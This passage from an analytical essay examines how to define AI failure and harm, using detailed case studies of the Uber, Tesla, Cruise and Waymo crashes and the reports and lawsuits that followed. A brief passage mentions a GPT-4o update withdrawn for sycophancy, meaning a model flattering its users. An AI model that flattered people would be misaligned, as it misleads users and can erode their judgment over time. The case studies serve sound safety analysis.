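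$$\frac{H}{(1+\rho)^t}.$$

Suppose a robotaxi service prevents 10 injuries this year but draws so many passengers from a railway that the railway closes. People then drive more, which causes 30 similar injuries 40 years from now. If future injuries count as much as present ones, the service does more harm than good. If future injuries are discounted at 3% a year, the 30 later injuries count as only 9.2, and the service does more good than harm. The result changes at a discount rate of about 2.8%. In guidance issued in 2003, the White House budget office told federal agencies to use rates of 3% and 7%, and the service would do more good than harm at either rate.

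We can sensibly give later harm less weight because it may never happen, or because medicine may have improved by then. We can account for those reasons directly, as a lower probability or a smaller injury, but they don't make a broken leg matter less just because it happens later. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later was "ethically indefensible". But if we don't discount at all, tiny and speculative effects on a very large number of future people can outweigh a child's injury today. Beckers and colleagues don't settle this, but they point out that defining harm in terms of utility connects it to the long argument over how to discount the utility of future generations.

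Designers often set a discount of their own. In reinforcement learning, a reward usually counts for less the later it arrives. If a car makes ten decisions a second and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99, a reward one minute away has only about 0.2% of its full weight. That may be fine for learning to brake, but the car won't learn to account for tomorrow's congestion unless its designers add a term to the objective that represents it.

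A company shouldn't set the discount rate for harm to other people, because a high rate makes its product look better while other people suffer the harm. Users can accept risks to themselves but not to their neighbours, and people who aren't born yet can't take part in the decision. A legislature or regulator has a better claim to set the rate, since the public can at least see its choice and replace the people who made it. It should publish the rate before the results come in and show whether the verdict would change at other plausible rates, as it would for the railway.

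### Whether anyone can test a long-term verdict

Judging a system over a long enough period lets both its critics and its defenders put off admitting they were wrong. A critic who predicts that robotaxis will ruin public transport, and finds the buses full in 2030, can say that the damage will show by 2050. A company whose robotaxis have clogged the streets can promise that the benefits will come by then. Even in 2050 they might disagree about what the robotaxis had done, because fuel prices, new railways and changes in where people work would also have affected traffic.

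This is a serious objection to any definition that sets no date for measuring harm. It has less force if people agree on the date and the measure in advance. For example, a city could license 1,000 robotaxis for three years and record bus use in the districts that have them and in similar districts that don't. If it announced beforehand that a fall of more than 5% relative to the similar districts would count as a failure, the result could go against either side. Harm that might appear after the three years would remain a hazard, which can justify precautions but doesn't yet belong in a record of failures.

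Early signs can help when harm develops slowly. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks. Such a test can show whether a new model flatters more than the last one, but it can't measure what years of flattery do to someone's judgment. Someone also has to follow users over a longer period and check whether the scores predict harm. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which regulators begin with pilot studies, review the results on a regular schedule, and change the safety requirements accordingly.

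## The 2018 Uber collision under each definition

A pilot study exposes people to a system before anyone knows how safe it is. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90 SUV. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was behind the wheel.

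The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the federal investigation. The road was dry and the streetlights were on. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, and was traveling close to the 45 mph speed limit. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The median had signs against crossing, but it also had decorative bricks in a pattern that looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

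### The last six seconds

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was early enough to stop. The software never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label | Predicted movement and the car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
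| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
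| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room to steer round; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

(The car was already losing a little speed at the end because it was due to turn right at the next junction.)

The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It couldn't calculate a speed from the one position left, so it often predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to give her a speed, the software predicted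 that she would move with the traffic. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until it was too late to avoid the collision.

The discarded positions would have been enough to predict the collision, at least roughly. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median kerb when the sensors first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left lane, which began about 20 feet from the kerb, judging by the lane widths that NTSB gives. She had therefore walked 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 5.9 feet per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the car arrived, which is very close to what happened. The car was still 243 feet away when she entered the left lane, and with full braking it could have stopped in a little over 70 feet.

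Uber's designers had also made no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software did not assign these pedestrians a goal of crossing, though it might still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and could measure their speed. The company knew that people jaywalked. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

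### Why the car did not brake

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a rate of change in deceleration (jerk) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. It then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

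After the second had passed, the car would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car would sound an alarm and slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

We can estimate how much these rules mattered. At 1.2 seconds, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it needed a deceleration of

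$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22} \approx 8.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

This was above the software's limit of 7 but below the roughly 9 that police measured for the car on that road. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the car just in time, or at least slowed it to a much less dangerous speed.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Because of the jerk limit, the brakes would have taken more than a second to reach full strength, and the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, quadrupled the jerk limit and allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision.

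### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took over. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them, usually by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found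 that a standard XC90 could avoid the dummy or slow considerably before hitting it.

Uber later solved both technical problems by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's commands took priority. So it was feasible to keep Volvo's automatic braking enabled, although it took extra work.

### The operator

With those brakes off, Vasquez was the last protection. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down toward where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes before the collision she looked down 23 times, and she was looking down for five of the last six seconds. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

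The operator told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the system, but the tablet's records showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times in self-driving mode. Researchers in many fields have found that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare, a problem called automation complacency. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

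Uber's cars recorded their operators, so the company could have checked how closely they watched the road. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the rest. Its self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

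### The official cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It called these "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

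Raji and Dobbe mistakenly write that the NTSB declared "the official cause of the accident" to be Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB's probable cause concerns Vasquez, and the agency cited safety culture only as the source of the contributing factors at Uber.

But they are right about the general direction of the investigation. The statement of causes doesn't mention the changing labels, the discarded positions or the delay before braking, though the investigators describe all three elsewhere in the report. The NTSB expected unfinished software to make mistakes and concentrated on what Uber had done to keep those mistakes from hurting anyone. It also described Vasquez's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. If so, replacing Vasquez with another operator under the same arrangements would have been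 a weak remedy, and the order of causes in the official statement is a poor guide to what needed fixing.

### Sorting the links

Using the distinctions from the earlier section on causes, with one more category for operation and management, the links in the chain look like this:

| Link | Category |
|---|---|
| No goal of crossing for pedestrians away from a crosswalk | Incomplete specification |
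| Labels that kept changing | Probably faulty learning |
| Discarding earlier positions when the label changed | Faulty engineering |
| Braking limits, the one-second delay, and no hard braking to reduce severity | Wrong specification |
| Switching off Volvo's emergency braking | Faulty engineering and management |
| Watching a television show while the car drove | Faulty operation |
| One operator per car, unchecked recordings, no safety plan | Faulty management |

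The changing labels are the hardest to categorise. NTSB doesn't describe how Uber trained the software to recognise objects. More pictures of people pushing bicycles at night might have helped, in which case the problem would be faulty learning. But the software also followed a set of priorities for combining its three kinds of sensor, and these may have caused some of the changes. At one point, NTSB attributes the failure to label Herzberg as a pedestrian to the missing provision for jaywalkers, though elsewhere it writes that the software could identify such pedestrians but didn't assign them a goal.

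Raji and Dobbe note that journalists focused on the software's failure to identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk. Adding a goal of crossing for pedestrians would not have helped Herzberg unless Uber had also corrected the software's labels, because it labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Keeping her earlier positions would probably have helped more, since they would have shown her sideways movement whatever the label.

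Discarding those positions counts as faulty engineering here because it was a mistake in how engineers built the tracking, and training would not have removed it. But the software did what its engineers had designed it to do, and the system reported no faults during the trip, so it wasn't a malfunction in the car industry's sense.

The braking rules also belong under specification, because the car followed them exactly. They look less strange given the assumption that an attentive person would brake when the software did not. That assumption was part of the specification too, and Uber's own disciplinary records showed that it was unreliable.

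If the car had learned perfectly, it would have labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from the start and kept that label, so it would also have kept its record of her earlier positions. It might then have predicted her path from her speed and stopped in time. Strictly, the perfect-learning test does not clearly show that the specification was at fault in this collision. But the braking rules were wrong, and they would have mattered again whenever the car detected someone late, such as a child who ran out from behind a van.

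Any one of several repairs, including Volvo's brakes or an attentive operator, would probably have prevented the death. Uber also replayed the crash with its software from September 2018, which identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That version contained several changes, so the result doesn't show which of them was enough.

### Road testing as exploration

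Raji and Dobbe treat the crash as a problem of safe exploration, another item on Amodei and colleagues' 2016 list. Safe exploration means limiting the harm a system does while learning by trial and error, which requires it to try actions with uncertain results. Raji and Dobbe include harm that occurs while developers collect training data, and they argue that companies testing cars in public risk the lives of pedestrians and other drivers to get that data.

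The description fits what Uber was doing in Tempe. Its centre there existed to test the driving system and provide data for improving it, and Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months before the collision to focus on this work. The tests therefore exposed people on North Mill Avenue to risk without giving anyone a ride.

The car wasn't exploring in the narrower sense used in reinforcement learning, which means trying out different actions to see which earns the most reward. It was following its existing software on a route that the fleet had driven about 50,000 times. A learning algorithm that explored more cautiously would have changed nothing, because the company made the decisions that created the risk.

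The wider sense is still useful because the same remedies apply. Amodei and colleagues suggested exploring in simulation, staying within situations where mistakes are recoverable, and having people oversee the system. Uber had done some of this by keeping to mapped routes, avoiding motorways and heavy rain, and employing operators. But it let the cars drive at up to 45 mph at night with only one operator. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and limited cars to 25 mph, at which they have less than a third of the kinetic energy they have at 45 mph. Each car carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

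A company can also train a driving system on records of past driving. Qi, Li and colleagues point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) that training only on recorded data removes the physical risk of exploring, but the system may behave unpredictably when conditions differ even slightly from the recordings. So someone eventually has to test the system on a real road, and the developer must decide how much protection the people on that road should have.

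### The verdicts

All the main definitions apply to the crash, because even a test car counts as deployed once it is on a public road.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended and harmful behaviour from poor design | Accident | Nobody aimed at the harm, and feasible changes would have prevented it |
| Harmful and unexpected results | Disputed | Uber expected the software to fail |
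| Specification failure, narrow sense | Yes, in part | The braking rules relied on an operator who might not be watching |
| Specification failure, broad sense | Yes | A death, whatever the cause |
| Loss to society | Failure | A pedestrian died, and the loss was preventable |
| Harm compared with an attentive operator | Harm | She would probably have lived, or been hit more slowly |
| Harm compared with the car's own procedures as the default action | No harm from the software | It followed its design |

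Whether the car departed from its designers' intentions depends on which part of the six seconds we look at. They wanted it to recognise people and avoid them, and it did neither. But in the last 1.2 seconds it waited and then sounded an alarm instead of braking hard, as they had designed it to. If "unintended" applied only to behaviour, someone could argue that this fatal behaviour was intended. Applying the word to the harm avoids that conclusion, because nobody at Uber wanted the car to hit anyone.

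The collision counts as a failure under both the narrow and broad senses of specification failure, but the two senses would lead investigators to different repairs. An investigator using only the narrow sense might rewrite the braking rules and the provision for pedestrians but still leave one operator alone in the car with a phone. The broad sense covers the whole chain of causes but gives no guidance on where to start.

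The crash harmed both society and the designer. Uber stopped its road tests everywhere the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. A definition that required both kinds of harm would therefore also count this crash as a failure. An approach that starts from losses would have identified the problem sooner, because a car travelling at 45 mph with unfinished software and nobody watching the road is a hazard even when nothing happens, as during the 26.5 seconds on the first lap.

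If we set the default utility at crossing unhurt, the car strictly harmed Herzberg, because she fell far below that default and several available actions would have spared her. Someone might object that she caused her own loss, since she had taken methamphetamine and Arizona law required her to give way to cars. But she had been in view for more than five seconds, whereas the man who throws himself in front of a robotaxi leaves it no time to stop. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians anywhere on the road, so she could reasonably expect a driver or the car to be looking out for her.

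If we define harm by comparison with a default action, whether the software harmed anyone depends on the default we choose. If the default is to do what Uber's software was designed to do, the software harmed no one, which shows why a company's own procedures make a poor default. If the default is for the operator to follow Uber's rules, she would have been watching the road and Herzberg would probably have lived. If the default is a human driver watching television in an old car without emergency brakes, that driver might also have killed Herzberg, in which case she was no worse off.

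If Vasquez had been driving the same Volvo herself, its emergency braking would have been on, and she would have had more reason to watch the road because she would have been steering. Uber's system took away the emergency braking and probably made her less attentive. In this situation, the car was very likely more dangerous with the automation than without it.

### Could an expected failure be unintended?

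Raji and Dobbe write that Uber's and Tesla's products "were *expected* to fail", because the companies were effectively testing them on the public. The NTSB likewise refers to the "expectations of failure" that come with a system still in development. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, went further in a statement attached to the report, writing that the crash "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and this sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place".

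Uber clearly expected its software to make mistakes, which is why it employed operators. It doesn't follow that it expected a death. Let $m$ be the chance that the software makes a mistake on a given trip that would kill someone unless the operator stepped in, and let $d$ be the chance that the operator is looking away at that moment. If the two are independent, and an operator who is watching always prevents the collision, the chance of a death on that trip is

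$$m \times d.$$

Uber knew that $m$ was above zero, but its plan depended on $d$ being close to zero. On Vasquez's last trip, $d$ was about 0.34, so an operator like her would have prevented only about two-thirds of the deaths. Uber could have estimated $d$ for its whole workforce from its recordings, but it rarely checked them, even though it had already caught 18 people using their phones.

The danger was harder to see in the fleet's earlier record. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. In two more, a pedestrian had vandalised a stopped car. One of the remaining two involved a bent post in a cycle lane, and in the other the operator hit a parked car while swerving away from oncoming traffic. None of the 37 involved a car hitting a pedestrian. Someone who looked only at this list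 could have believed the arrangement was working.

So the death was unintended in the sense of "not aimed at", and it remains an accident under the first 2016 wording. It is much harder to call it unexpected, because Uber had good evidence for both parts of the risk, even if nobody there put them together. Landsberg mostly objects to the excuse that people hear in the word "accident", and he is right that Uber shouldn't have that excuse. But predictability alone doesn't make a harm intended. If it did, we couldn't distinguish Uber from a company that ran people over deliberately.

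### The legal outcome

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and returned the case to Maricopa. She wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further.

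Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article, asks whether it was reasonable to expect her, or anyone else, to respond instantly when the system failed. But the NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to respond if she had been watching. The better argument in her defence is that Uber had her work alone and almost unsupervised at a job that people are known to do badly.

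Vasquez pleaded guilty before trial, on 28 July 2023, to the lesser charge of endangerment, according to LAist, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. MLex's *Driver in Uber autonomous vehicle pleads guilty in Arizona crash* (2023) reports that the offence would become a misdemeanour only if she successfully completed her probation.

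## Tesla in 2016, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo's school buses

Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road. Most people who supervise a car's automation are owners who bought the feature to make driving easier, and usually only the car checks whether they are watching.

### The Tesla crash at Williston

On 7 May 2016, a lorry was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, when a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit the side of its trailer. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver, who was alone, died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), he was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a combination of adaptive cruise control and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so he was still responsible for driving.

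Neither the car nor the driver braked. The driver's last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, almost two minutes before the crash. Investigators calculated in NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that he should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, a car covers about 230 metres in that time. A driver who took two seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped in about 145 metres.

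The car also had automatic emergency braking, which worked whether or not Autopilot was on. Its camera system had learned to recognise vehicles from many images of their rear ends, and its radar was set up to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The car would brake only if both systems detected a vehicle, and neither was designed to detect the side of a trailer crossing the road.

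Other manufacturers' systems had the same limit. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers, and none said its emergency braking was designed for crossing traffic. On a test track, a Mercedes did no better than a Tesla. An industry research project had concluded in 2011 that braking for crossing traffic was unreliable, partly because it was hard to add without making cars brake unnecessarily. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, or any incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed".

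On a strict engineering reading, the braking system did not fail, because it stayed within its specified limits. More training images of the backs of vehicles would not have helped, so the limit came from the specification and not from faulty learning. That limit was not necessarily a mistake, because the specification relied on the driver to deal with crossing traffic. Whether the specification was adequate depends on how reasonable it was to rely on the driver for this.

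### How the car checked for attention

The car used the slight turning force of hands on the steering wheel as a proxy for the driver's attention, and had no way to detect where the driver was looking. The proxy is poor because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, or watch the road closely with both hands in his lap.

Even by this measure, the driver at Williston was hardly involved. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time. The car displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. He always responded before the second, louder chime, and the warnings stopped. Above 45 mph, the first warning could take up to five minutes to appear, and a car going 74 mph travels about six miles in that time. A driver could keep Autopilot running indefinitely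 by touching the wheel every few minutes.

The car was also on a road where, arguably, Tesla's manual advised against using Autosteer. The manual described the feature as intended for freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps. Lorries don't turn across traffic on such roads, so a car that drives only there has much less need to detect crossing lorries. US-27A had ordinary junctions, but Tesla's software classed it as a "preferred roadway" and would have let the car cruise there at up to 90 mph. However, Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a central divider and clear lane markings, and US-27A fits that description.

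The NTSB calls restrictions that the software enforces "hard constraints", and instructions in the manual and on the screen "soft constraints". Tesla relied mostly on soft constraints to limit the types of road where drivers used the system. It could probably have used a hard constraint, because the software already classified roads to limit the car's speed.

### Misuse or a bad specification?

The NTSB reached a different conclusion from NHTSA about the same crash. It found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

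Over-reliance means trusting automation to do more than it can. Raji and Dobbe cite *Humans and Automation* (1997), a well-known paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, which calls over-reliance "misuse". Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a task without enough regard for how this will affect the people left to supervise it. The driver at Williston could have been misusing a system whose designers had made that kind of mistake.

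Better automation can make the problem worse. NHTSA's report describes a General Motors study in which drivers with perfect automatic lane-keeping seemed to take long glances away from the road slightly more often than drivers with an imperfect version. If the software makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000 and the driver is looking away 10% of the time, the formula from the Uber case gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash per trip. If an update halves the mistakes but the driver begins to look away 30% of the time, the chance rises to 1.5 in 10,000.

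NHTSA noted in its report that a risk from reasonably foreseeable misuse can count as a defect in American law, and that companies have to design "with the inattentive driver in mind". It considered a distraction of more than seven seconds uncommon but foreseeable. It still cleared Tesla, because the company's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and had tested safeguards against this.

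The agency also calculated that crashes serious enough to set off an airbag fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. This is weak evidence about Autopilot because the figures included miles driven with Autopilot off. Also, only about a third of the cars had any recorded mileage from before the installation, so much of the comparison was between different cars.

Tesla improved the design within months, which is a stronger point against the original. An update in September 2016 shortened the time before the first warning at high speed to two or three minutes and switched off Autosteer for up to an hour if a driver needed three warnings. The driver at Williston had heard six chimes in 41 minutes, so a rule like this would probably have either locked him out of Autosteer before he reached the lorry or led him to hold the wheel.

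The crash seems to have been both misuse and a specification failure in the narrow sense. The driver ignored clear instructions. But a specification includes assumptions about the people who will use a system, and Tesla assumed a level of attention that its own engineers knew drivers might not give. The emergency braking is a less convincing example of a specification failure, because nobody in the industry could do much better at the time.

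Raji and Dobbe connect the crash with "safe interruptibility", a term from AI research for a person's ability to stop a system. The driver could have stopped the Tesla at any moment by pressing the brake, but a working override is useful only if someone is ready to use it. Raji and Dobbe picture him as "bewildered and terrified", which is conjecture. The car recorded no reaction from him, and he may never have seen the lorry.

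### The Benavides verdict

The only person killed at Williston had chosen to use Autopilot, but the victims of a later crash had not. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

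In August 2025, a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million to punish the company. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

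Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in the summer of 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which business groups ask the appeals court to throw out the verdict. The groups object to a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

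The jury could divide responsibility between misuse and bad design. Its percentages are a judgment about liability, not a measure of how much each cause contributed to the crash. The NTSB, by contrast, does not assign fault, and federal law bars using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

The business groups' objection has some merit, since a company needs to know in advance what the law requires of it. NHTSA also compared Tesla's emergency braking with what other carmakers offered. But if usual industry practice were the only standard, a safeguard that every company left out could never count as missing. Earlier sections used a stricter condition, that a feasible change would have prevented the harm. This condition also suits third parties better, since Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to Tesla's warnings and McGee's promise to pay attention did not protect them.

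### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

Cruise's robotaxis had no driver. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the light, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and drove away. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

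Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm commissioned a technical report from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Both firms' reports came out in January 2024. Exponent found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, when the woman was in front of it. The software had lost track of her position just before the car hit her. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not classify them as part of a person or track them.

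After a collision that its software considered minor, the car would move out of traffic. This rule had an obvious purpose in San Francisco, where stopped robotaxis had repeatedly blocked emergency crews. But Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out more.

By the perfect-learning test, this looks like faulty learning or faulty engineering. If the car had located the woman exactly, it would have stayed still, so the collision doesn't show that pulling over after a side impact is wrong. Cruise similarly blamed the collision-detection software in its November 2023 recall notice, which covered 950 vehicles.

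The rule was also at fault, because it let the car move without first ruling out that somebody was underneath. The braking rule from the section on causes applies here too, if $p$ is the probability that a person is under or against the car, $C$ the harm of driving over them, and $F$ the harm of blocking the lane until someone checks. With $C = 1000$ and $F = 1$, the car should move only if $p$ is below about 0.001. But $p$ can hardly be that low when the car has just hit something after tracking a pedestrian nearby and losing her. Even a real side impact can leave someone beside the wheels. The designers had therefore given the car a rule that was too sensitive to perception errors like this one. Better perception would have spared this woman, but so would a requirement to stay still whenever a person might be under the car.

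The baseline is much easier to choose here than in the Santa Monica collision. The robotaxi had already stopped, and the woman would plainly have been better off if it had stayed where it was. The dragging therefore strictly harmed her. The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and may bear most of the blame for her injuries, but the robotaxi still added to them.

### What Cruise left out

The morning after the crash, Cruise employees met officials from the city, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 people at the company already knew about the dragging. The employees at the meetings planned to rely on a full video to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. The company also left it out of its statements to the press.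 The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement with prosecutors.

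None of this makes the car's behaviour any more or less of a failure. People at Cruise decided what to tell officials, and the dragging would have been the same if they had disclosed everything within an hour. Their silence mattered because the rest of the fleet was running the same software. Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare, but for three weeks California authorities were deciding whether to leave the cars on the road when the company had not clearly told them about the dragging.

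### Waymo and the school buses

In American states, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, extended so that children can cross. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had probably been other such incidents.

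Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes the school district's letter about one car that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road". The district wanted Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off, and in November Topka emailed the company on behalf of NHTSA to ask whether it would (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its software fixes were sufficient.

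Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature made its cars move out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no known problem of this kind until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

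This is another case with two defects. A car that predicted perfectly would have known that a bus with its stop arm out wasn't waiting to get past, so the perfect-learning test points to the prediction software. The order of priorities was also wrong, because a robotaxi has to stay put until the stop arm folds back, even if it really is in the bus driver's way. The wrong priority had apparently been in the software for some time without effect, like the mistyped cost described earlier, until a change elsewhere exposed it.

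Waymo updated its software so that getting out of the way no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus. It installed the update between 5 and 17 November, so all 3,067 affected vehicles already had it when the company formally recalled them in December. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the defect.

### The wrong answer in Austin

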